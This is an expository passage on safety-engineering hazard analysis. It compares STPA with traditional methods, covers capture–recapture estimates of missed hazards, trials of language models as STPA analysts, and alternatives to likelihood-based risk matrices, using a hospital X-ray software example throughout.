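Another study in the same report, which K. Johnson presented in 2017 for MIT and the US Air Force, does give percentages. Separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. One team used STPA. The other used functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which engineers list a system's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed. Johnson compared how well the results covered nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers. FHA missed five types entirely, and these contained about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four types, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. If the known scenarios are the ones in the STPA, the overall share that FHA missed is:

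0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75

FHA missed about three-quarters of the scenarios. But Johnson's project extended STPA to coordination, so the test covered the subject the extended method was designed for. A test on worn-out parts might have favoured a method based on failures. The percentages also leave out any scenarios that FHA found and STPA missed.

Kim mentions two earlier cases in a presentation on using STPA for subsea systems. A US missile defence system had already been through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months on an STPA of it. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The Japanese space agency JAXA tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything that its fault tree analysis had found, plus additional hazards. The JAXA case is useful because the comparison covered hazards missed by either method, but the result from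 one spacecraft may not hold elsewhere.

### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

In two American defence projects, Leveson herself compared the results of an STPA with the official risk assessment for the same system.

The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter dealt mainly with component failures. For example, it rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the software developers had followed a rigorous process. Leveson objects that backup hardware protects against random failures but not design errors, and that careful programming does not fix a bad requirement. She says that STPA found realistic scenarios leading to every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable, and she uses this in a wider argument against likelihood ratings.

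The helicopter's de-icing system shows how the two analyses differed. If one of the two main generators stops supplying power in icing conditions, the crew has to switch on a third, auxiliary generator to keep ice off the rotor blades. The official assessment covered damage to the auxiliary generator. The STPA also covered the crew failing to switch on a working generator, which could happen if the cockpit warnings were poor. Fixing that problem would require a better warning rather than a more robust generator.

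The STPA also covered the lost communication that contributed to American fighter jets shooting down two Black Hawks by mistake in 1994. The official assessment left out this loss of communication. The accident was well known long before either analysis, so the STPA did not predict it, and the official assessment's omission is hard to excuse.

In the naval case, Leveson's group had analysed a new vessel's positioning system, which relied heavily on software. The people responsible ignored the STPA, and the vessel entered service based on the official assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine and suffered extensive damage. Leveson writes that the scenario behind the accident "sounds like" one that STPA had identified.

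If she is right, this is an actual prediction, because the STPA came before the accident. However, she does not compare the scenario with the findings of an accident investigation or say how many other scenarios the STPA contained. If there were 200, a few would probably resemble any collision. She gives no counts for the Black Hawk either, and she describes the evidence from these projects as anecdotal. She also originated STPA and is comparing her own group's results with someone else's.

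### Looking for hazards that STPA missed

Thomas and Van Houdt include a table of 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. The entries that compare methods usually describe what STPA added, and no entry describes a hazard that another method found and STPA missed. STPA may have missed nothing in these projects, but more likely few people checked. Thomas and Van Houdt chose which entries to include, and most come from talks at the annual STAMP/STPA workshops, where speakers tend to present successes.

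A comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, was less favourable to relying on STPA alone. It covered six approaches to hazard analysis for digital controls in nuclear plants. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record, EPRI's presenters said that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. The four main ones were STPA, two kinds of FMEA, and event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial event. EPRI did not develop STPA, so it had less reason to favour it. Its conclusion suggests that the other methods added something that STPA lacked, although event trees may have been included more to trace consequences than to find hazards.

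A method can also miss a hazard that it has no way to represent. Thomas and Van Houdt report that engineers at the helicopter maker Bell planned to add their STPA findings to their existing analyses but found that FHA could not represent some of the unsafe behaviours. STPA, in turn, has difficulty representing purely physical relations, such as the dependence of the Boeing 787's smoke system on the battery that malfunctioned. An engineer doing an FMEA would go through the equipment piece by piece and have to ask what happens when that battery fails.

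Another document on the NRC website claims only that STPA can be more effective than traditional methods for hazards with systemic causes. This fits the evidence better than a claim of general superiority, as the engine shutdowns and the de-icing scenario both have systemic causes.

The results may also depend heavily on who leads the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an experienced STPA facilitator and that success is limited without one. Becoming a facilitator usually takes years of leading large projects. This requirement is reasonable for a difficult method, but it lets supporters of STPA dismiss unfavourable results by blaming a missed hazard on a poor facilitator. A hospital whose staff have only read the handbook should not expect to do as well as the teams in these studies.

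### Why a longer list can still be incomplete

Boeing engineers carried out an STPA of a system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during flight tests. They did so partly because their chief pilot had asked how they could prove that they had "thought of all the ways this thing can go wrong". Thomas and Van Houdt report that the STPA produced many scenarios that nobody had considered, even though engineers had already used the system in similar tests. The team changed the software and the procedures as a result.

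This was a valuable outcome, but it did not answer the pilot's question. To answer it, the team would have needed to know how many scenarios existed, which nobody knew. A list of 50 scenarios would look the same whether there were 52 to find or 500.

Even the number 50 depends on how finely the team divides its entries. One hospital analyst might write a single scenario in which the software misses an urgent finding because the patient was lying down. Another might write separate scenarios for a collapsed lung, a misplaced feeding tube and air under the diaphragm. The second list is three times as long, but it gives the hospital much the same reason to have a radiologist immediately read any scan taken with the patient lying down.

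In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to list hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails. The first list had 1,159 hazards, but only 50 were left after they merged similar ones, an average of about 23 entries per distinct hazard. If someone had compared the size of the first list with an expert's list of 60, the difference would mostly have reflected repetition.

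This problem is worse in comparisons between methods, because the entries are of different kinds. A row in an FMEA describes how a part fails, while a UCA describes a command in a context. In Thomas and Van Houdt's table, the defence company L3Harris reports that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques. That figure means little without a rule for what counts as one hazard. A judge can avoid much of this difficulty by checking each list against the same set of known flaws, as in Thomas's cooling-system comparison, but the result then applies only to known flaws.

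### How far analysts agree

If two competent teams apply STPA to the same system and find different hazards, at least one team has missed some. Carlucci and colleagues expected different teams to find different sets of hazards, and other researchers have tried to measure the difference.

Thomas and Van Houdt write that, after Rolls-Royce's results appeared, several organisations used the engine control as a case study to measure how consistently people with standard STPA training found its flaws. They also compared the results with those of teams using the standard aviation methods. The STPA analysts "consistently" identified the flaws, including the most serious one, while the other teams overlooked some. This suggests that the original finding did not depend on one gifted analyst, but the report does not give the number of analysts or the share who found each flaw.

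Even a figure of 100% would measure agreement only on a few known flaws, and two teams can agree on those while differing widely on everything else. Suppose one team analysing the X-ray software finds 40 scenarios and another finds 30, with 20 in common. Both lists might include the patient who was lying down. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different scenarios, but only 20 of them, or 40%, are on both lists.

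In the drone exercise, the defenders had anticipated 10 of the attackers' 21 attacks. Even two excellent teams would probably disagree somewhat, because the attackers were looking for ways to cause harm and knew less about the design than the defenders.

In the hospital example, the second team found 10 scenarios that the first had missed, which may justify the cost of a second analysis. The size of the overlap between the two teams' results also gives some information about the scenarios that neither team found.

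### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture–recapture, the fish-counting method mentioned earlier, turns that overlap into a number. Software engineers have borrowed it to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it separately. The reasoning is the same for hazards. If the second team's 30 scenarios are a fair sample of everything there is to find, then the first team's share of that sample is an estimate of its share of the total. The first team found 20 of those 30, or two-thirds. Its 40 scenarios should therefore be about two-thirds of the total:

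40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have seen 50 scenarios between them, so the estimate is that 10 remain.

The calculation is simple, but somebody has to decide which entries match. One team may have written "scanner produces unusually bright images" and the other "software receives images unlike its training data". A generous judge would count these as the same scenario and a strict one would not. The hospital's result changes a great deal with the number of matches:

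| Scenarios in common | Different scenarios seen | Estimated total | Estimated number unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |

The estimate also tends to be too low when both teams work from the same control structure. It leaves out scenarios that the shared diagram cannot represent. It is also biased low for the scenarios that both teams could find, because the diagram leads them to look in the same places. This increases the overlap between their findings, which lowers the estimate.

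An invented example shows the size of this effect. Suppose there are really 100 scenarios. Half of them follow from arrows that are easy to see in the diagram, and each team finds 80% of these. The other half depend on details that the diagram barely suggests, and each team finds 20% of those. If the teams work separately, the expected results are:

- Each team finds 40 + 10 = 50 scenarios.
- They have 32 + 2 = 34 in common.
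- Together they have seen 50 + 50 − 34 = 66.
- The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74.

The hospital would conclude that about 8 scenarios remain, when 34 do. The estimate is too low, though neither team made a mistake, because the shared diagram made some scenarios much easier to find than others.

In the JAXA comparison, which is an extreme case, STPA found everything that the fault tree analysis had found. Suppose the fault trees had contained 12 hazards and the STPA 40 (both figures are invented). The estimated total would be 40 × 12 / 12 = 40, which means that the STPA had missed nothing. But fault trees usually consist mainly of component failures, so the overlap would mainly measure how well the STPA found those, and the estimate would be right only if it found all other hazards equally well.

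The estimate can also be far too high. If one team studies the software and the other studies the radiologists, their lists will hardly overlap, which inflates the estimate. The method works best when the teams have the same task and the same boundary but work independently.

None of the comparisons above reports the figures needed for this calculation, the length of each list and the number of entries in common. A hospital could try it by having each team draw its own control structure and having the teams agree on rules for matching entries before anyone sees the lists. The hospital would still be wise to treat the estimate as a minimum, so an estimate of zero unseen scenarios would be a poor reason to stop looking.

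### Language models as analysts

A language model could supply a second list in minutes, and people have been trying this since at least 2024. In an early trial, Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked it for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. Its answer began with malfunctions of parts, such as the thermal control system, although under the handbook, a hazard should be a state of the whole system. When Thomas asked for a correction, ChatGPT replaced these entries with other component failures and described them as following the rules.

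After 22 prompts and about two hours, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards. Thomas's reference list, from earlier human analyses of satellites, has three. He says a motivated beginner usually needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of STPA, 10 to 20 minutes to carry it out, and one to three rounds of review. No group of beginners did the task alongside ChatGPT for comparison. Thomas used only simple prompts because people had been proposing that approach. He expected the software would probably improve.

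His main worry was that wrong answers would look reasonable to anyone without STPA training. He examined this with STPA itself, treating the human facilitator as the controller and ChatGPT as the process. One UCA is that the facilitator accepts incorrect or incomplete results. This could happen because ChatGPT accurately reproduces the handbook's list of common mistakes, so the facilitator believes it has avoided them, or because the results arrive so quickly that the facilitator checks only for the errors people usually make. A better model would not remove either scenario and might make both more likely, because people check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong.

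Hong and colleagues used a language model differently to analyse their hiking app. They adapted the STPA procedure to ordinary software and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, suggest entries for people to review. The work began with 20 stakeholder groups, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and 145 losses. Analysing all the losses for hazards then took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

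The model was most useful for breadth. Hong and colleagues say that without such a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, including the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The team then had to narrow the results down, choosing 3 of the 50 merged hazards to work on and examining in detail a single control action, in which data scientists change the model version or its instructions. This led them to notice that nobody in their first design was responsible for checking the monitoring screen regularly.

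Thomas would probably have objected to some of the 50 hazards. One is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance. This describes a missing remedy without naming the harmful state, so it could lead developers to build a dashboard without asking what it should show. Hong and colleagues' position paper does not compare the results with an expert's, so its numbers measure how much a model can generate but not what share of the app's hazards it found. Hong and colleagues also warn that developers without safety training might do a more superficial analysis with the model's help.

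Later projects have given language models narrower tasks. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, for instance, an ordinary program lists the paths and the model only evaluates them. The program applies the same procedure every time, which addresses one of Thomas's complaints, that ChatGPT failed to carry the handbook's rules from one prompt to the next.

The trials by Thomas and by Hong and colleagues used models from 2024. Newer models are much more capable, so neither trial is a good guide to a current model's performance. A useful test would give a current model and several human teams the same system to analyse, with flaws known only to the organisers. The organisers would have to keep those flaws out of the model's training data. Thomas noticed that ChatGPT seemed to reuse exact phrases from published STPA examples, and a model asked to analyse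 the Mars Polar Lander might identify the legs as the cause only because its training data included that explanation.

Two runs of the same model would not be independent teams either. Both would draw on the same training data and probably miss many of the same hazards. Their lists might overlap almost completely, and capture–recapture would then estimate that hardly any hazards were left to find.

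## Rating severity and likelihood without failure rates

A project team can't wait for a complete list of hazards before acting on the ones it has found. The hospital has to decide whether to spend this year's money addressing the problem of scans of patients lying down or that of an urgent list full of false alarms. Many engineers would make such a choice with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of severity and likelihood categories. Severity is how bad the loss linked to a hazard would be. Likelihood is a qualitative rating of how readily something may occur, unlike probability, which is a number.

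### The matrix in MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, contains a typical matrix. Leveson reproduces it in her paper on improving the risk matrix:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
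| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth row covers hazards that the designers have eliminated. A potentially fatal hazard that engineers expect to occur occasionally gets the level High. If a design change reduces its likelihood to remote, the level falls to Serious, and only eliminating the hazard takes it below Medium.

US defence programmes have to use a risk matrix. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT master's thesis that Leveson supervised, reports 23 interviews with people who work with these matrices, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. Some managers valued the matrix because everyone understands it and it quickly directs senior people to the highest risks. Other interviewees described "pencil-whipping", in which staff filled in the matrix to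 meet a deadline and prepared briefings that would "make the boss happy". Two organisations on the same project might define "low probability" differently and so give the same hazard different priorities. When a new component had no reliability data, managers had to make up the estimate.

Even so, a project whose STPA produces many scenarios needs some way to rank them. In the thesis's analysis of an imaginary military helicopter, a single pair of controllers, the operator and the flight software, accounted for 67 scenarios.

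### Severity from losses

Severity is easier to rate than likelihood, because STPA has already linked each hazard to the losses it can cause. Leveson proposes that stakeholders rank the losses and then base each hazard's severity on that ranking. This is simpler than rating the severity of each component failure. To rate the loss of a helicopter's altitude display, for example, an analyst would have to work out what the crew would do without it, in what weather and how close to the ground. The analyst would have to repeat this for every possible failure, and a complex system has an enormous number of them.

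Gregorian and Yoo divide each loss into four grades that match the columns of the matrix. For harm to people, the grades are:

1. Death or permanent total disability
2. Permanent partial disability, or an injury that needs hospital treatment
3. An injury that costs working days
4. An injury that costs no working days

If the hospital used these grades, it would put hazard H-1 in the first grade, catastrophic, because a patient with a collapsed lung who waits six hours may die. All 16 unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the hospital's 24-cell context table lead to H-1, so they would all be catastrophic too. That leaves only the first column of the matrix, where frequent, probable and occasional events are all rated High. Even if the hospital rated the 16 UCAs carefully, most could still end up in the same cell.

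Leveson writes that when the consequences are uncertain, a worst-case analysis gives every event a high severity, while an analysis of the expected case may be too optimistic. For example, if most patients with a partly collapsed lung recovered after a five-hour wait, the expected-case severity could be marginal even if some of the others died.

Severity is more useful for separating hazards that lead to different losses. If the hospital also counted a patient's return for a second X-ray as a loss, a hazard that led only to that loss would belong in the last column, well away from H-1. Inserting a chest drain into a healthy patient is harder to grade. It would usually mean a longer hospital stay, which is the second grade, but the injury can kill, so a strict worst-case rater would put it in the first grade with everything else.

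### Leveson's objections to likelihood

Leveson thinks the larger errors come from the likelihood rating. Engineers often base it on past events, but organisations usually build a new system because existing ones no longer meet their needs, so the new one is likely to have more software and a different design. Even if the design stayed the same, people would start to use it differently, and its surroundings would change.

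Software adds a second difficulty because it does not wear out. Engineers can calculate how often a pump fails by testing many pumps as they wear out, but the X-ray software gives the same wrong mark every time it receives the same image. A second copy running as a backup would give that mark too. How often patients are affected depends on how often such images arrive, which changes when the hospital opens a new ward or buys a scanner.

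Another objection is that analysts rate failures one at a time. Leveson describes a helicopter crew flying in poor visibility who might lose their altitude reading, heading, airspeed or internal communications. A competent crew could probably cope with any one of these losses, so each gets a low rating. Several at once could easily cause an accident, but the combination has no entry in the matrix. Rating every combination isn't practical, because a system with 100 possible failures has 4,950 pairs alone.

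Raters who assign low ratings also tend to assume that people will notice a problem and respond correctly. Leveson finds this ironic, because investigators often blame the same people after an accident. She also points out that the surroundings can affect both severity and likelihood. If a ship's positioning system fails in open water, a collision is less likely and probably less serious than in a crowded harbour, so a rater can't rate either severity or likelihood without deciding something about the other.

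Her last group of objections concerns human judgement and draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who can't easily think of a cause for an event tend to conclude that it is unlikely. They give too much weight to sudden, dramatic causes and too little to slow ones. If the first explanation they find seems weak, they tend to rate the event as improbable without looking for a better one. A hospital team would quickly think of a computer crash but might never consider that ward doctors could gradually stop looking at routine images.

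STPA can correct some of these judgements, as Leveson's Black Hawk comparison suggests, because it gives raters scenarios to consider before they choose a category. Her objections are strongest before a system exists. After a year of use, the hospital would have its own records of missed findings. Those records would be little help in judging next year's scanner, but they would be a much better guide than a guess made before installation.

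### How a matrix can reverse the order of risks

A risk matrix can mislead even when its estimates of severity and likelihood are exact. Leveson cites *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices* (2008), in which the risk analyst Anthony Cox argues that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe events are less frequent than mild ones.

Cox's example gives each risk a probability and a consequence, which is severity expressed as a number. Both lie between 0 and 1, and they are related by:

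probability = 0.75 − consequence

The size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its consequence. A two-by-two matrix splits each axis at 0.5. It rates a risk low if both numbers are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are above. Three risks on the line come out as follows:

| Consequence | Probability | Size of risk | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
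| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

The largest risk on the line is rated low, and every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. For a medium rating, one number must be above 0.5, which leaves less than 0.25 for the other, so their product is below 0.125. For a low rating, both numbers lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and their product is above 0.125. A manager who dealt with the medium risks first would always be working on the smaller ones, and would do better choosing at random.

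The pattern Cox assumes, in which more severe events are less frequent, is common. The hospital probably has many scans that wait a few minutes too long and few that wait six hours. Real risks don't all lie on one line, though, and a matrix does better when the severe events are also the frequent ones. Replacing the likelihood axis does not remove the problem if the new axis also sorts a continuous quantity into a few boxes.

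### The case for ranking anyway

Risk analysts can accept much of this and still object to leaving out likelihood. If a hospital can afford only one remedy, its choice implies a view about which scenario matters more, even if nobody writes that view down. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) discuss STAMP from the perspective of risk analysis and argue that analysts of complex systems still need to address uncertainty.

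This is a strong argument against stopping at an unranked list. If nobody rates the scenarios, the team may choose the cheapest remedy or defer to the most senior person in the room, and colleagues will have no stated reason to challenge. It is a weaker argument for the usual likelihood categories, because confidently rating a scenario "improbable" can end a discussion that would have continued if its likelihood had been left open. Leveson also accepts the need for a ranking but disagrees about what it should measure.

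### Ranking by strength of controls

Leveson keeps the matrix but enters hazards in it instead of component failures. She takes severity from the losses and replaces likelihood with strength of controls, a rating of how well engineers can eliminate, reduce or detect the causes of a scenario.

Her helicopter example shows where the rating comes from. The main rotor tends to turn the body of the helicopter, and the crew counter this with pedals. In one UCA, the crew do not press the pedals far enough, lose control and hit an obstacle or the ground. They might not realise that they need more pedal for any of five reasons:

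- The instruments are faulty.
- The instruments work but show too little in poor visibility.
- The crew misunderstand how the flight control system will carry out their commands.
- They are confused about which mode the automation is in.
- The feedback from the controls is wrong or inadequate.

Backup instruments would help with the first cause, and a better display would help with the second. The third needs training and a better display, and the last two need changes to the system's design and feedback. An engineer can discuss these remedies before the helicopter exists, when nobody could say how often a crew will misjudge the pedals.

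Leveson suggests four levels of strength, with 1 the strongest. Here they are with possible controls for the hospital's scenario in which the software misses a collapsed lung because the patient was lying down:

| Level | Strength of controls | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance | Scans of patients lying down bypass the software and go straight to a radiologist |
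| 2 | Design can make the cause rarer or control it | The supplier retrains the software on more scans of patients lying down |
| 3 | The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the harm | A radiologist checks the routine list every half hour for scans of patients lying down |
| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | Radiographers learn to telephone a radiologist if an image worries them |

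She says the scheme may be too simple. Raters could also score how good a control is within its level, or give credit for combinations, such as a design change with training as a backup. For critical hardware failures, engineers can still calculate how much a backup component helps.

The ranking assumes that stronger controls make a hazard less likely. That is reasonable, and Leveson says it is better than applying old hardware failure rates to a new system or "making up probabilities" for everything else. But the ranking doesn't account for how often the cause arises. A rare network cable fault and a body position that radiographers see 30 times a day could both be at level 3, though the control has far more chances to fail with the second.

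### Rating the hospital's two scenarios

Raters could disagree about the level for the scenario with patients lying down. One might choose level 1 because the hospital could route these patients' scans past the software, having learned that the scanner records the patient's position with every image. A second might know that radiographers enter the position by hand, that the form defaults to "standing", and that busy staff leave it unchanged. That rater might choose level 2, because some scans would still reach the software and the bypass would reduce the problem without eliminating it. A third might choose level 4 because the bypass depends on radiographers following a procedure.

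In the other scenario, false alarms fill the urgent list, and a patient with a real urgent finding waits more than an hour. The hospital could set an alert for any urgent scan that has waited 40 minutes and call in another radiologist. This fits level 3 because it combines detection with a response. At night, however, the hospital may have nobody to call, so the alert would not shorten the wait. A rater who thought mainly of nights might say that the hospital has no effective control, a case the four levels do not include. Someone else could propose raising the threshold for marking scans urgent, a level 2 design change that would send more scans showing collapsed lungs to the routine list.

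These disagreements are useful because the hospital can check the facts behind them, such as how the form works and who is on duty at night. It would have much less to investigate if people disagreed about whether the scenario was "occasional" or "remote".

The ranking has a less obvious problem when the hospital uses it to allocate money. Suppose the raters settle on level 1 for patients lying down and level 3 for the full urgent list. With strength of controls in place of likelihood, the first scenario has the lower risk, so a manager who funds the higher risk first would spend the money on the urgent list. But the first scenario is low-risk only if somebody builds the bypass. The hospital would leave its most fixable problem unfixed because the available fix had lowered its risk rating.

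Leveson rates potential controls early in a project, when engineers can still choose what to build, and says that risk rises if the design omits them. The hospital should therefore rate each scenario once with its current controls and again with each remedy it might buy. A remedy might move the scenario for patients lying down from level 4 to level 1, while an alert for the urgent list might move that scenario from level 4 to level 3. The size of the change is a better reason to spend money than either rating alone, although it doesn't show how many patients each remedy would protect.

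### Two scoring schemes for NASA

Leveson's group had already used more elaborate versions of this idea in two NASA projects. In the first, engineers compared hundreds of possible designs for future crewed space missions. Past missions offered little guidance because every design involved new technology and some introduced new hazards, such as nuclear power for spacecraft and surface vehicles.

The analysts listed hazards for each phase of a mission, such as launch and landing, and rated the worst loss each hazard could cause to people, the mission and equipment. Specialists then rated the cost and difficulty of possible remedies as low, medium or high, and their effectiveness from 1 to 4. A program combined these ratings in weighted averages to give each design a single figure for its remaining risk.

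This let NASA consider safety alongside factors such as mass while the designs were still easy to change. However, because the single figure is a weighted average, a good score for equipment can compensate for a bad score for people, to an extent that depends on the weights. The average excluded environmental damage because managers decided that every mission had to meet NASA's planetary protection standards and that these could not be traded off. A hospital could treat some losses in the same way by setting a minimum standard before scoring begins.

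The second project concerned new software tools for air traffic controllers. Air travel was already very safe, so the analysts asked whether each tool might make it less safe. They rated most criteria as high, medium or low, and the criteria included:

- How much the tool could reduce existing safety margins
- Whether controllers might become less aware of the traffic
- How far it would change the skills that controllers need, including the skills to take over from the tool
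- Whether it could fail in new ways that would be difficult to control
- Whether it could make an existing safeguard ineffective

These questions suit the X-ray software well, because the hospital had a working way of reading scans before it bought the software. The last question might have led somebody to ask what would happen to the ward doctors' informal checks. The analysts converted their answers into weighted numbers, so somebody again had to choose the weights.

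### Gregorian and Yoo's matrix

Gregorian and Yoo turned Leveson's four levels into a complete scoring system that fits the MIL-STD-882E matrix. They redefine risk as a combination of a hazard's severity and "mitigation effectiveness", their term for the strength of its controls. A design change that makes a cause rarer scores 3, detection with a response scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. If no mitigation is available, the score is 0. Mitigations that eliminate the cause, alone or in combination, get a label instead of a number.

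Raters add the scores, but count each level only once. Two design changes still score 3, because the thesis argues that any bonus for the second would be a guess. The highest possible total is therefore 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. To satisfy the military standard, each total corresponds to one of its likelihood categories:

| Total score | Mitigation effectiveness | Corresponding category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least effective | Frequent |
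| 1 | Somewhat effective | Probable |
| 2–3 | Moderately effective | Occasional |
| 4–5 | Very effective | Remote |
| 6 | Most effective | Improbable |

Raters also give severity a new score. They judge how severe the outcome would be with each mitigation on its own, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), then average the scores and round down. For example, a guard rail on a mountain path makes a fall less likely but no less deadly, whereas a safety net makes it less deadly. The thesis recommends that the people who invent the mitigations not judge severity, because they may overrate their own ideas.

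One scenario from the imaginary helicopter shows the whole calculation. The operator misunderstands what the flight control system is doing, gives no input at a critical moment and loses control. Without mitigations, the severity is 1 and the effectiveness is 0, so the risk is High. The thesis proposes three mitigations:

| Mitigation | Effectiveness | Severity with this mitigation |
|---|---|---|
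| Monitors that warn the operator of approaching danger | 2 | 4 (negligible) |
| An emergency system that acts if the operator does not respond in time | 2 | 3 (marginal) |
| Training in procedures and techniques | 1 | 2 (critical) |

The first two are both forms of detection, so they count once, and the total is 2 + 1 = 3, which corresponds to a likelihood of occasional. The average severity is (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 3, or marginal. In the MIL-STD-882E matrix, an occasional event with marginal severity is a Medium risk.

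One flaw in the method is that adding safeguards can raise the risk rating. In the same example, if the designers installed only the warning monitors, the effectiveness would be 2, which is still in the occasional row, and the severity would be 4, so the risk would be Low. Adding the emergency system and the training raises the rating to Medium, because averaging lets a weak mitigation cancel part of the benefit of a strong one. Raters could avoid this by judging severity once, with all the mitigations in place.

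The average also treats the four severity categories as evenly spaced, so the step from negligible to marginal counts as much as the step from critical to catastrophic. Leveson's objection to calculating with ordered categories in ordinary matrices applies here too. Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge a similar doubt about their effectiveness scores. They considered scales such as 1, 5 and 15 but kept 1, 2 and 3 because these are easier to use and nobody knew how much better one kind of mitigation was than another.

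The link to the standard's categories is the least convincing part. A hospital that retrained the software, added a half-hourly check and gave radiographers a short course would score 6, which corresponds to "improbable", even if the retraining had barely helped. A reader who saw "improbable" in the matrix would take it to mean that patients will rarely wait too long, although nobody had estimated how often they will. Gregorian and Yoo say they would rather use mitigation effectiveness alone and included the categories for organisations unwilling to give up probability.

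Gregorian and Yoo tried the method at two levels of detail. When they scored all 67 scenarios individually, mitigations eliminated 30, or 45%. When they grouped the scenarios into 39 narrower hazards, mitigations eliminated 16, or 41%. These best-case figures apply only if the project adopts every mitigation. Grouping also hid two scenarios that scored below 3 for effectiveness. No group scored that low, so a manager who saw only the grouped matrix would not have known about them. Gregorian and Yoo still prefer the grouped version for large projects because it produces clearer safety requirements.

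### Exposure and controllability in cars

Car manufacturers use a rating that separates two things that "likelihood" usually mixes together. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It asks for three ratings of each hazardous event:

- **Severity**, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries
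- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, for how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous
- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm

None of these ratings is a component failure rate. Exposure concerns the driving situation, and the analyst assumes that the malfunction occurs. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, which sets how strict the development process must be. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

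Suppose an automatic brake engages for no reason on a motorway. Motorway driving is common (E4), a collision from behind could kill (S3), and the driver behind may be unable to stop (C3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. At walking pace in a car park, the same malfunction might rate E4, S1 and C1, for a total of 6 and no integrity level. These ratings are illustrative, but they show how much a malfunction's level can depend on where it happens.

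For the X-ray software, exposure would include how many patients the hospital scans lying down. Leveson's ranking lacks this information, but the hospital can count it. Controllability would include whether a ward doctor looks at the image and spots the collapsed lung. Rating this conflicts with STPA, because analysts can't rely on that doctor under its worst-case rule. Caution is sensible, since a missed finding rated fairly controllable while doctors still checked most routine images would have been rated wrongly a year later.

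Leveson also disputes how the result is used. A higher integrity level calls for more rigorous development, but she says assigning levels of rigour to software has no technical or scientific basis. Developers could follow the strictest process for the X-ray software and still train it on data from the wrong patients.

### How recent AI-enabled projects rank their results

Recent projects have mostly used simpler ratings. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) presents an analysis for the US Department of Defense. It covers a language model with retrieval, which searches a store of documents and uses what it finds to write an answer. In the fictional test case, analysts use the system to study competitors and answer questions from senior leaders.

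Long lists of hazards had proved overwhelming and repetitive in discussions with users, so the team reduced its STPA to six general scenarios. Specialists in AI then rate how prevalent each one is likely to be, and users rate how much it would damage their work:

| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
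| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| A user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| The system gives unacceptable content in reply to a harmless request | Low | Low |

"Technical risk" is another name for likelihood, but the raters have some basis for rating it. For the first scenario, they consider whether users will ask for complex reasoning, whether the stored documents contradict each other, and how users will judge an answer. Like strength of controls, these are features of the system that people can check. Dividing the work between AI specialists and users also makes sense, because a specialist may not know how much harm a wrong answer would do.

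The presentation keeps the severity and likelihood ratings separate, which avoids arithmetic with ordered categories but leaves the ranking partly open. The undetected poor answer clearly comes first. Second place could go to the malicious user if a project multiplied the ratings, or to the answer that nobody can correct if it put severity first. This ranking is for deciding what to test, so a mistake would waste testing time or leave a weakness undiscovered. A project that used the same table to decide which safeguards to build would need to settle the order more carefully.

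*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to the X-ray example, rates severity and immediacy together and has no separate rating for likelihood. It analyses a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot support these patients themselves because of the radiation. The team used STPA to analyse mistakes by radiographers and patients, and SHARD to analyse technical and procedural problems. In SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if each step were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.

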